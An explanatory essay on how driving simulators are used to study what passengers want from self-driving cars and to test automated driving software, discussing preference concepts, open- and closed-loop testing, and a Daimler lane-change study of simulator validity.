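# Driving simulators as a way to learn what people want from self-driving cars and to test whether the cars are safe

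## The two uses of a driving simulator

A driving simulator imitates driving without putting a car in traffic. It can be a large machine that tilts and slides a car body in front of a projected road, or a program with no seat or screen. Developers of self-driving cars put a person in a simulated car to find out how that person wants it to drive. They also connect an automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on) to a simulated world to find out whether it drives safely.

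Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that the American company Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026. All of them were on city streets, after California barred its cars from freeways and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*, reported that Baidu's service Apollo Go was in 30 cities, at stages from first tests to fully driverless operation. It also reported that commercial service in Wuhan had stopped after several cars broke down there in late March.

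### One lane change, two questions

A car carrying one passenger might come up behind a vehicle stopped in its lane and move into the next lane to pass it. It can do this briskly, by staying in its lane until it is fairly close and then crossing quickly, or gently, by starting early and moving over gradually. Which would the passenger want, and is either safe?

In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the range. They ran Apollo, an open-source automated driving system, on a simulated Austrian motorway and varied the settings of its planner, the part that works out the car's path and speed. With the brisk settings, a lane change took 2.5 to 3.7 seconds and the sideways acceleration peaked at about 3.4 to 3.5 m/s², roughly a third of gravity. With the gentle settings, it took 5.2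 to 6.2 seconds and the acceleration peaked between 2.0 and 2.8 m/s². The other vehicles in these runs were moving, but the figures are good enough for a stopped one too. A dozen numbers define a driving style in this planner. One of them, the penalty on abrupt changes in the sideways path, ranged from 3,000 to 8,000 in the brisk settings and from 20,000 to 60,000 in the gentle ones.

The two questions are hard to separate because the way a car changes lanes affects both comfort and safety. At 100 km/h, the briskest lane change takes 2.5 seconds and covers about 70 metres, while the gentlest takes 6.2 seconds and covers about 170. The gentlest therefore has to start some 100 metres earlier, which is possible only if the sensors have detected the stopped vehicle by then. It also gives a car approaching from behind more than twice as long to reach the gap. The briskest loads the tyres harder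 and throws the passenger about more. So a passenger may well prefer the gentle lane change but sometimes be safer with the brisk one.

Bi and colleagues' results do not show which version a passenger would prefer, because there were no passengers. A clustering algorithm produced the labels "aggressive" and "conservative" by sorting 425 simulated runs according to how the car moved, and tests with drivers are still to come. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares simulated braking with simulated swerving when another vehicle changes lanes. Swerving reduced the peak deceleration by 87% compared with braking alone, and it also scored better on a standard comfort formula. However, that formula uses the vehicle's acceleration, and the paper calls for measurements at the passenger's seat before drawing conclusions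 about how the ride feels.

### Set-ups for people

To find out what passengers want, researchers have to show them something, which can be anything from a written sentence to a real car.

The cheapest way to learn what people want from a self-driving car is to ask them in writing, for example whether it should move over early and gently or late and fast. Researchers can ask thousands of people in a day, but each person will picture a different road. A top-down animation shows everyone the same coloured rectangles, with the same gap and timing, but not from a passenger's viewpoint. A video from inside the car does show that viewpoint. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports a study in which 74 American licence-holders watched simulated automated driving online over three days. They judged the displays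 inside the car, not its driving style. The paper justifies the method by saying that online studies reach people whom laboratories tend to miss, and that researchers cannot get hold of the real technology. The second reason is now weaker in cities where anyone can hail a driverless taxi, but researchers still cannot make the taxi pass the same stopped van in two different ways.

A seat, a screen and a steering wheel let a person drive as well as ride, so they can show their preferences as well as state them. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, describe driving simulators ranging from fixed desktop rigs like this to full-motion platforms. A virtual-reality headset is a fairly cheap improvement on the screen. It surrounds the wearer with the road, so they can look over their shoulder and see the next lane, and it can record where they look. According to Ebel, Miazga and colleagues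 (2026), in *MRDRIVE*, its drawback is that the wearer loses physical contact with the car's interior and has to reach for virtual buttons.

None of these set-ups pushes the passenger sideways. A moving-base simulator does, by tilting and shifting the seat or cabin. If the platform has limited travel, it can reproduce the start of a push more easily than a push that lasts several seconds. Some researchers compare these simulators with a real car. In *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (2025), each participant drove one lap in a real vehicle, then four laps in different simulated versions of it, in random order, and rated each lap immediately afterward. Few laboratories can afford a large moving base, and those that have one find it hard to adapt.

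Mixed reality combines real and virtual parts. Ebel and colleagues put people in a stationary physical mock-up of a cabin and gave them a headset with cameras, so they saw the actual dashboard and their own hands, with a virtual road outside the windows. VR-OOM and MAXIM, two earlier systems that they review, provide real motion by seating the participant in a moving car driven by a test driver, while the headset shows only a virtual world. In a third system, XR-OOM, the participant drives a real car and sees the real road through the headset's cameras, with virtual objects added to it. The stopped vehicle from the example could be one of those objects, and hitting it would do no damage. These three systems all need a car and somewhere to drive it.

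In the last set-up, known as the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden human drives a real car on a real road, and the passenger is led to think of it as automated. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision passengers, reviews several versions, including one that gave participants a steering wheel that did nothing and another that concealed the driver of a people-mover behind a large screen. The forces, smells and traffic are real, but the hidden driver cannot repeat a lane change exactly or produce a gap of a given length. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a reverse version, in which people in a simulator meet a programmed car and believe that a human is driving it. This version suits studies of the driver in the next lane, who has to make room for a car changing lanes.

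Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces chosen physical properties of real driving, so ranking these set-ups by fidelity gives different results depending on the properties chosen. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* points out that most simulators leave out nearly everything that matters to a blind passenger, since their designers put their effort into the picture. Fidelity also differs from behavioural validity, which is how closely people's actions, feelings and answers in the simulator match those on the road.

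### Set-ups for software

Developers can test whether the lane change is safe without a passenger. They usually begin with everything simulated and then swap in real parts of the car. The part under test is said to be "in the loop". The table follows the definitions in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The last row is an exception, because it lists separately a form of test that the regulation includes under vehicle in the loop.

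| Test | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | An early version of the algorithm, on an ordinary computer | The car, its electronics, the road and the traffic |
| Software in the loop | Program code, up to nearly the final version, on an ordinary computer | The same |
| Hardware in the loop | The final electronics of one part of the car, running the final software | Everything that sends signals to that part or receives them |
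| Vehicle in the loop | A whole car, on a test bed or a test track | Some or all of its surroundings |
| Mixed reality in the loop | A moving car and the track around it | Extra vehicles or people, which reach the car as artificial sensor signals |

Each kind of test catches different faults. With software in the loop, a developer can test the lane change overnight with thousands of combinations of speed and gap. Checking whether the car's own computer works out the path quickly enough requires the real hardware, and checking whether the steering and tyres follow that path requires the whole vehicle. In mixed reality, the real car swerves at speed around a stopped van that exists only in its sensor data. The last kind of test uses a plain test track with physical dummies, where the regulation requires the approval authority to carry out or watch certain tests. These include encounters with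 a stationary car and, for any vehicle that can change lanes, lane changes.

The regulation's list also includes "driver in the loop", a driving simulator with controls for a human, which engineers use to test how people and automation work together. In the regulation's terms, the person is another component that can be real while the rest is simulated.

### Open loop and closed loop

Whether the software's decisions affect the simulation matters as much as which parts are real. In an open-loop test, the surroundings don't respond to what the software does. Typically a program plays back a recording of a human driver. At each moment the software receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a path. The program scores the proposal, often by its distance from what the human did next, and the recording continues along the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the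 simulated car, and what its sensors receive next depends on where the car has gone. Under the European regulation's definition, the simulated objects also respond to the system's actions.

Many tests fall in between. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes the three modes of nuPlan, a benchmark that developers use to compare planners. The first is open-loop. In the second, the software moves its own car while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. In the third, the other vehicles follow a simple traffic model and react. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses the halfway arrangement of replaying recorded traffic because real movements are more lifelike than those of many traffic models, with the known drawback that the other cars ignore the car under test.

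Suppose the recording shows a human who passed the stopped vehicle early and gently while a van was still far back in the next lane. The software instead plans to wait and then change lanes briskly. An open-loop test that measures distance from the human's path counts this as an error, even if the software's plan is safe. The test also doesn't show whether a small steering error would have grown over the next few seconds. If the software moves its own car but the van only repeats its recording, the later lane change may put the car directly in front of the van, which then drives into it where a real driver would have braked. With reactive traffic, the van brakes, but the result depends on whether the traffic model brakes as people do.

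These differences change results a good deal. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for seven planners. UniAD, whose proposed paths were closest to the human driver's, had the second-worst closed-loop score, 37.7 out of 100. The best closed-loop planner scored 65.9 with a larger open-loop error. Newer open-loop scores, which are based on collisions and progress along the proposed path, predicted closed-loop results much better. Across eight planners, their ranking had a 0.90 correlation with the closed-loop ranking. Eight is a small sample, though, and the planner with the best safety scores dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop, where a planner loses points for driving too slowly.

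*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that further training slightly raised the open-loop score of a planner called Qwen-Drive. In closed-loop tests, where the planner drove the simulated car among reacting traffic, the same training raised its collisions from 13 to 57 and its departures from the drivable area from 28 to 118. Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that they depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and it recommends using both kinds of test. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that software "passed in simulation" if it comes without details of the test.

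### Where the two uses meet

Researchers often use the same simulator to study people and to test software. CARLA, an open-source program built on a game engine, is a standard tool for testing driving software, and researchers also attach steering wheels and headsets to it. In *CARLAverse*, Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten (2026) extend it so that human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in different laboratories can share one virtual street. They argue that artificial road users are poor at negotiating with others in traffic through small actions such as hesitating, yielding and making eye contact. In a shared simulation, a person driving a virtual van, for example, can decide whether to let another car in.

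The two uses overlap further when software learns its driving style from people. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had thirty people use a gaming wheel and pedals to drive twenty scenarios, such as overtaking, in CARLA. They trained driving software on the recordings, partly with a reward function, a formula that scores a way of driving, and then tested the software in closed loop in the same simulator. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had fifteen people drive each of their routes three times, with instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. Their software looks up how people drove in similar situations under the chosen instruction. It was also tested in CARLA, and its average speed was about 20% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one.

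Both projects record how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that drivers prefer their own manual style when the car drives itself.

Using one simulator for both jobs could also hide errors until someone rides in a real car. A wheel and pedals on a desk give no sideways push, so people may change lanes in CARLA faster than they would tolerate in a real car. Software trained on their driving would then learn these faster lane changes. If the simulated tyres also gripped slightly better than real ones, the software would pass a closed-loop test in the same program. The tyre error is an example of the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one.

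## What a "true" preference about driving could mean

Researchers can check whether simulated tyres grip too well by comparing them with real ones. It is harder to check whether a simulator gives a wrong picture of a passenger's wishes, because "what the passenger wants" can mean several things, and these can differ even for the same person.

In the earlier example of the stopped vehicle, suppose a passenger says before setting off that the car should change lanes briskly. When it does, they tense up and grab the door handle. After twenty rides in the same car, they no longer mind. Did the passenger want the brisk lane change?

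### Five readings

| Reading | What it means | Answer for this passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | What the person says they want | Brisk |
| Revealed | What the person picks when they have to live with the choice | Unknown until someone offers a choice |
| Felt | How the person reacts while the car is doing it | Gentle |
| Settled | What the person wants once further rides no longer change the answer | Brisk is acceptable, perhaps no more than that |
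| Reflective | What the person would endorse after thinking it over with all the relevant facts | Open |

A stated preference is the easiest to collect, but it depends on the question. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 people ride along a simulated English road in a moving-base simulator. The participants rated how comfortable each driving style was on one day, and how natural it was, or how close to their own driving, on another. They found a defensive style more comfortable than an aggressive one, but those who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire gave the aggressive style higher naturalness ratings. The same passenger could therefore, without contradiction, find the defensive style more comfortable and the aggressive style more natural.

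Economists tend to trust what people choose more than what they say they want. But a choice shows only which of the available options a person preferred, and a passenger who presses a "brisk" button may just be late for a train. If they press "gentle" the next morning, their revealed preference has changed. Developers often treat the way a person drives, which is also a kind of choice, as evidence of how that person wants to be driven.

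Feelings during the ride need interpreting too, even though they seem more direct. People tense up on a rollercoaster and then queue for another go, so tension doesn't always mean they dislike the ride. The preference people settle into once they are used to the car is also ambiguous, because they may stop minding how it drives without wanting it to drive that way.

On the reflective reading, the passenger would have to know things that no ride can teach, such as the safety drawbacks of starting early and moving over slowly. They would also have to know that their tension will fade. A sensible person who knew all this could still prefer either driving style.

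These distinctions also apply outside driving. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that a "preference" in decision theory is just an ordering of two options, which one can interpret as a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgement. For a car maker, a useful definition of a true preference is how a person would want the car to drive if they had real, informed experience of its driving. This definition combines the settled and reflective readings. It is also the hardest on the list to measure, so researchers mostly measure something else and hope that it approximates the true preference.

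### How people drive and how they want to be driven

The most common substitute is the person's own driving, as in the projects that trained software in CARLA on recordings of people at a gaming wheel. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether it is a good substitute. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile course with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. At a later session they rode through parts of the course as passengers, in four versions: their own driving, another participant's driving, and an aggressive and a defensive drive recorded by the researchers. The researchers did not tell the students that one version was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out wobbles in the steering. The students rated each version for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and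 how much they would like it for everyday use.

The researchers compared the versions using a defensiveness score based on measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012). On each task, between 80 and 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67% were wrong about which one that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they took for their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

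The p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the test treats some sixty ratings as independent when they came from only fifteen people. The results for lane changes were also mixed. When a slowing car ahead forced the lane change, several students had left more room than even the defensive version did, and the average preference was slightly more aggressive than their own driving, though the difference was not significant. One of these students watched their own recording and complained that it left more room than they would have. When another car was coming up fast in the next lane, the students preferred a more defensive lane change than their own. So a passenger who asks for brisk driving may want it only when no car is coming up from behind.

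Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator did not move, which may have dulled the students' sense of speed, and they think a more realistic one might give more accurate results. The direction of the error is unclear. Without forces on their bodies, the students may have driven faster than they would on a road, but they may also have put up with more as passengers. The researchers add that the students could only pick the best of four driving styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

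A moving simulator gave a similar result. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, put people in a full car cabin on a moving platform and secretly recorded how they steered along five kilometres of winding rural road. The car then drove them along the same road in four styles. On average, they rated ride comfort 8.40 out of ten for the passive style, 7.92 for a style that kept to the middle of the lane, 7.06 for the replay of their own steering and 5.80 for a sporty style. Only 18% clearly recognised their own replay.

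I would be a mistake to read the replay's low mark purely as a verdict on people's own style.

Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, so the recordings probably contain some clumsy steering that they would not do in a real car. Ten of the original 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, so the results leave out the people most sensitive to how the car moved.

The study also shows that people can feel a difference they hardly notice. Under the passive style, the car moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks, but only 15% of the participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic. Participants also rated how relaxed they felt at fixed points during each ride, and these ratings showed an effect that a questionnaire about what they had noticed would have missed. When a truck approached, the ratings barely changed under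 the passive style, while under the sporty style the average fell from 0.45 to 0.10.

In both studies the participants chose among ready-made styles, whereas *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) let 14 people create their own. The participants drove a motorway route by hand in a moving-base simulator, then rode along while adjusting acceleration, lane changes and following distance on a screen. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the participants' own driving, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps. The software may have caused some of these differences. For instance, the paper does not list lane position among the settings, so the more centred driving may not reflect what the participants wanted. The longer gaps are better evidence of their preferences because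 they could set the following distance themselves.

*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from a real motorway. The researchers asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive out as they normally would and back the way they would want an automated car to drive. They scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive) by speed and following distance. The normal drives averaged 0.38 and the desired ones 0.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants then rode the same route in a car that drove very defensively. Those whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who drove more aggressively rated it 1.83.

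The simulator studies may have been wrong, but the method differed as well as the road. Unlike a passenger, someone demonstrating a style has their hands on the wheel and knows what the car will do next. Basu and colleagues warn that people may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. When Vasile and colleagues asked afterwards which style people would like in an automated car, 26 of the 42 named the defensive ride they had just had, alone or with other styles. That is closer to the simulator results than the comparison of the two manual drives suggests, but it is not conclusive, because the defensive ride was close to their own driving for about half of the 42.

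I think the fair reading is that a recording of how someone drives is a poor guide to how they want to be driven.

Most of the evidence suggests that people prefer a gentler driving style, but the evidence on how much gentler, and in which situations, is far weaker. This matters for software that learns a driving style from such recordings.

### The argument for simulators

If neither what people say nor how they drive manually is a reliable guide to what they want from a self-driving car, the natural next step is to let them experience the ride and see what they prefer. There is a case for doing this in a simulator.

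1. A person has a preference about the car's driving before anyone asks.
2. Realistic experience of the driving brings that preference out.
3. A good simulator supplies realistic experience.
4. So a good simulator reveals the person's preference.

Studies that compare simulated rides with real ones can test (3). The problems with (1) and (2) would remain even with a perfect simulator.

*The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of psychological experiments that count against (1). It opens with an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic, who wrote the review, thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because people construct them while answering the question.

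The best-known evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The gamblers also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. One explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and lower it too little, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, including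 the possibility that people behave differently when psychologists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted.

Something similar happened when people compared two highway safety programmes. Asked to choose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, a passenger who picks "gentle" from two buttons might set a slider to something fairly brisk, and it would be hard to say which answer reflected their true preference.

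In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic claim only that people often construct their preferences. People are most likely to do so when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, as a first ride in a self-driving car is.

One can reply that it doesn't matter where a preference came from. If a passenger gives the same answer with buttons, with a slider and in ratings during the ride, and gives it again next month, the preference is real enough to design a car around. Some preferences do become stable. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon (2008) found that the preference changes that accompany a decision faded within a week, and in one experiment within fifteen minutes. Simon takes this as a sign that people construct preferences for the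 decision at hand, but it also means that they had a baseline to return to.

The kind of experience people have also affects how stable their preferences become. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and pay. Some students began with twenty hard choices, where they had to give up one thing to gain another. Others began with twenty easy ones, where one noise was as loud and as long as the other but paid more. The students who began with hard choices ended up with stable preferences but thought they knew little, while those who began with easy choices had unstable preferences but thought they knew a lot. So a passenger's confidence is poor evidence that their preference will last. A simulator session should make people weigh trade-offs, such as a gentler lane change against a longer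 wait behind the stopped vehicle.

The strength of the objection to (1) also depends on which kind of preference is meant. Before their first ride, a passenger has no opinion about a lane change that takes 2.5 seconds, but they probably already tend to tense up at a certain sideways push, much as a person can have an allergy before encountering the pollen. For felt preferences, then, (1) is roughly true. For settled and reflective preferences, a weaker premise is enough: that the person would arrive at the same preference by any sensible route. The simulator is then one route among several, and the test is whether it produces the same preferences as real rides.

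The problem with (2) would arise even if nobody could tell the simulator from a real car. The passenger would still tense up on the first ride, and a researcher who stopped there would record "gentle". Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish two ways in which preferences develop. People may gradually find the trade-off that suits them, or the trade-off itself may change, as when someone who hated their first sip of beer comes to like the bitter kinds. Further rides make the answer more accurate if the passenger is finding their trade-off, but if they are acquiring a taste, the first answer was accurate when they gave it and is now out of date.

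Tastes in automated driving may change with experience. Vasile and colleagues gave participants a single automated ride, after which their trust in automated systems rose from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may become comfortable with more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. Neither study shows what people prefer by the twentieth ride, and Shah and colleagues leave changes over time to future research. Simulators could be well suited to studying these changes because they can repeat the same event, such as a van stopping in the same place, twenty times in an afternoon. However, getting used to a simulated lane change that cannot hurt anyone may not be the same as getting used to a real one.

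Even after twenty rides, someone has to decide whether the later preference should count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences change both when they learn something and when they adapt to whatever is available. The later preference is better informed if the passenger relaxed because twenty lane changes had gone well, but if they relaxed because the car had no other setting, they may just have given up. A car maker could find out which by offering the gentle lane change on the twenty-first ride.

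### Passengers and citizens

More rides will not settle what a person prefers if they want one thing as a passenger and another as a member of the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that must either sacrifice their own passenger or kill pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more lives.

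In a further survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten others received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. A law requiring such sacrifices would not easily resolve this conflict, since the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

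Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. Participants answered written questions about rare events when the issue was new to the public, and the researchers warn that attitudes may change. Staging such dilemmas in virtual reality makes them more vivid but creates other problems. Still, nothing in the surveys suggests that people were confused about what they wanted. They had one preference as members of the public and another as passengers.

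A milder version of the conflict occurs in ordinary traffic. A passenger may like it when the car moves briskly into a small gap, but would want the car to wait if they were driving the van that has to brake for it. Simulator studies that put people only in the passenger's seat measure only the first preference. They could also put the same people in the van.

### Are preferences the right target?

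Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, writing about AI systems in general, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, which a record of the preferences alone leaves out. One passenger may want a gentle lane change because of a bad back, and another because it gives drivers behind more time. The two passengers give the same answers in traffic, but on an empty road only the one with the bad back still has a reason to care.

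Some passengers may also have no preference between a brisk and a gentle lane change without finding them equally good. If the two were exactly tied, making the gentle one half a second quicker would lead the passenger to prefer it. If it doesn't, the passenger has what the paper calls a preferential gap, where the options are good in such different ways that neither is better overall. A study that forces people to choose will record a preference anyway, so it is worth letting them decline.

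Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards instead of preferences. The standards should suit the system's social role, and the people concerned should negotiate and agree on them. A self-driving car's role might be that of a good chauffeur, who obeys the law, leaves other drivers room and avoids frightening passengers, even those who say they enjoy speed.

Much of the reply is in the paper itself, which accepts that software can reasonably learn and follow preferences in narrow settings where people readily weigh one value against another, such as time against comfort. A choice between two safe lane changes fits that description well. The chauffeur's standards rule out forcing the van to brake hard, but on a clear road a three-second lane change and a six-second one can both be good driving, which leaves little basis for choosing except the passenger's preference. That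 preference has no bearing on which lane changes are safe enough to offer.

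## Why a more realistic simulator can give less accurate answers

In an experiment on almost exactly the lane change discussed so far, a simulator that reproduced the car's full sideways push gave less accurate answers than one that reproduced half of it. This is unexpected if a good simulator supplies realistic experience, because the simulator that copies the car most closely should then do best when researchers give people the same ride in a simulator and in a real car.

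### Same order or same numbers

Engineers can measure a simulator's fidelity without a driver, but they need people to drive it to measure its behavioural validity. Gerard Blaauw, who compared driving in a simulator with driving in an instrumented car in 1982, distinguished two kinds of behavioural validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numerical values as the road. It has relative validity if the differences between conditions have the same direction and a similar size as on the road, even if every value is too high or too low.

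Suppose passengers on a real road rate a gentle lane change 6 out of 7 for comfort and a brisk one 5. A simulator in which they rate them 5 and 4 has relative but not absolute validity, because it lowers both ratings by one point but keeps the difference between them the same. A simulator in which they rate them 6 and 3 has neither, because it triples the difference, even though it keeps the order right. A car maker who relied on it would give up too much time to make lane changes gentle.

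Researchers often look for both kinds with an analysis of variance, which breaks the average rating of a manoeuvre in a given setting into four parts:

average rating = overall mean + effect of the setting + effect of the manoeuvre + interaction

The setting is the road or the simulator. The interaction is whatever the other three parts leave unexplained, and it is nonzero when the difference between manoeuvres is not the same in the simulator as on the road. Relative validity requires no interaction. Absolute validity also requires that the setting have no main effect, meaning no effect of its own.

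These tests can detect a difference, but they can't show that there is none. In *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues point out that researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent, which is a logical and statistical mistake. In a literature search for *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) found that most studies that declared a driving simulator valid had relied on this reasoning.

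The mistake matters most in small samples. Suppose 28 people rate a lane change on a track and 22 rate it in a simulator, the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the simulator really lowers comfort by half a point. (The group sizes are from the experiment described next; the other figures are invented.) The usual test would miss the difference about seven times in ten, and the researcher might then declare the simulator valid.

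In an equivalence test, the researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those under half a point, and then checks whether the data rule out larger ones. With the same spread of ratings, a study would need about a hundred people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, even if the simulator were perfect. Another remedy is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a difference of some expected size. A value near 1 means that the data don't favor either one.

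### The lane change at Daimler

The surprising result came from an experiment at the German carmaker Daimler, whose researchers published it with two universities in 2017. Of the 72 participants, 28 sat in a Mercedes that drove itself on a closed two-lane track. It accelerated to 50 km/h in the right-hand lane, held that speed for about 2.5 seconds and then moved left to avoid a stationary vehicle. Each person experienced six versions of this lane change, with peak sideways accelerations from 0.43 to 2.68 m/s². The versions also differed in how early the peak came and how the push to the left compared with the push back to the right. In six other runs, the car braked behind a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h. After each run, people rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their preference for comfortable automated driving.

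The other 44 people had the same rides in a simulator, 22 in each of two configurations. They sat in a full-size car body inside a dome with a 360-degree picture, and the dome moved along a rail 12.5 metres long. In one configuration the car body stood crosswise on the rail, so movement along the rail felt like sideways motion. The simulator reproduced 100% of the real car's sideways acceleration in this position, but only about 17% of its forward acceleration and braking. In the other configuration the car body stood lengthwise, and the simulator reproduced 50% of the sideways acceleration and 60% of the forward acceleration and braking.

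A simulator needs a lot of room to reproduce a lane change in full, because it must move as far sideways as the car does, and a lane is about 3.5 metres wide. Anyone with both configurations would presumably have chosen the crosswise one for lane changes and the lengthwise one for braking. The table compares each configuration with the track. The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains.

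| Configuration and manoeuvre | Effect of the setting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise, lane change | p = .17, size .04 | p = .16, size .03 |
| Lengthwise, braking | p = .42, size .01 | p = .24, size .03 |
| Crosswise, lane change | p = .005, size .15 | p < .0001, size .17 |
| Crosswise, braking | p = .05, size .08 | p = .05, size .05 |

The researchers concluded that the lengthwise configuration had relative and absolute validity for both manoeuvres. The crosswise configuration had no relative validity for lane changes and, at best, weak relative validity for braking.

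The lane-change result is much stronger than the braking result. For braking, the interactions in the two configurations were almost the same size (.03 and .05), though only one was statistically significant. For lane changes, the interaction was more than five times as large in the crosswise configuration as in the lengthwise one. The non-significant results for the lengthwise configuration, from groups of 28 and 22, are weak evidence that it had absolute validity, meaning that it matched the track exactly, but the evidence that it came much closer than the crosswise one is much stronger.

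In a further analysis, peak sideways acceleration explained more of the variation in comfort ratings for lane changes than any other factor the researchers changed. On the track, comfort fell fairly mildly as the peak rose, but in the crosswise configuration it dropped sharply with even a small increase. A car maker using that configuration would have greatly overestimated how much passengers mind a brisk lane change.

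### Why half the push may feel right

The researchers favour the explanation that people underestimate speed in virtual scenes. On a given curve, the sideways push grows with the square of the speed, so someone who is driving at 50 km/h but thinks it is 35 would expect about half the push that a real car produces. If the simulator reproduces the full push, the car seems to corner more violently than it should. This arithmetic is only an illustration, because people also misjudge distances in virtual scenes. Still, it shows how making one part of a simulator, such as the motion, more realistic can make the whole experience less realistic when the picture is slightly off.

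Other experiments had already suggested that weaker motion can feel more realistic. In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) note that people often find full-strength motion too intense, and that earlier work puts the most realistic setting somewhere between 50 and 75%. The Daimler researchers fed the accelerations from the track straight into the motion system without using a computer model of the car, so their result can't be explained by the suggestion that such a model might exaggerate the forces.

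They did not measure how fast people thought they were going, so the speed explanation remains a plausible guess. They suggest testing it with a three-dimensional picture, which might improve people's sense of speed and make full-strength motion feel right. Another possibility is that the simulator's motion contained errors that grew with its strength. Even at 100%, the motion was not a perfect copy, because a filter weakened the slow parts of each movement to keep the dome within its limits.

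Some of these errors seem to do more harm than others. In a more recent German and Dutch experiment, 52 people rode through a recording of a city drive twelve times while researchers introduced faults into the motion. False movements made people sickest, followed by missing movements and then movements that were only too weak. The result gives engineers another reason to prefer a weak copy of the motion to a strong one with errors, although sickness isn't the same as discomfort during a single lane change.

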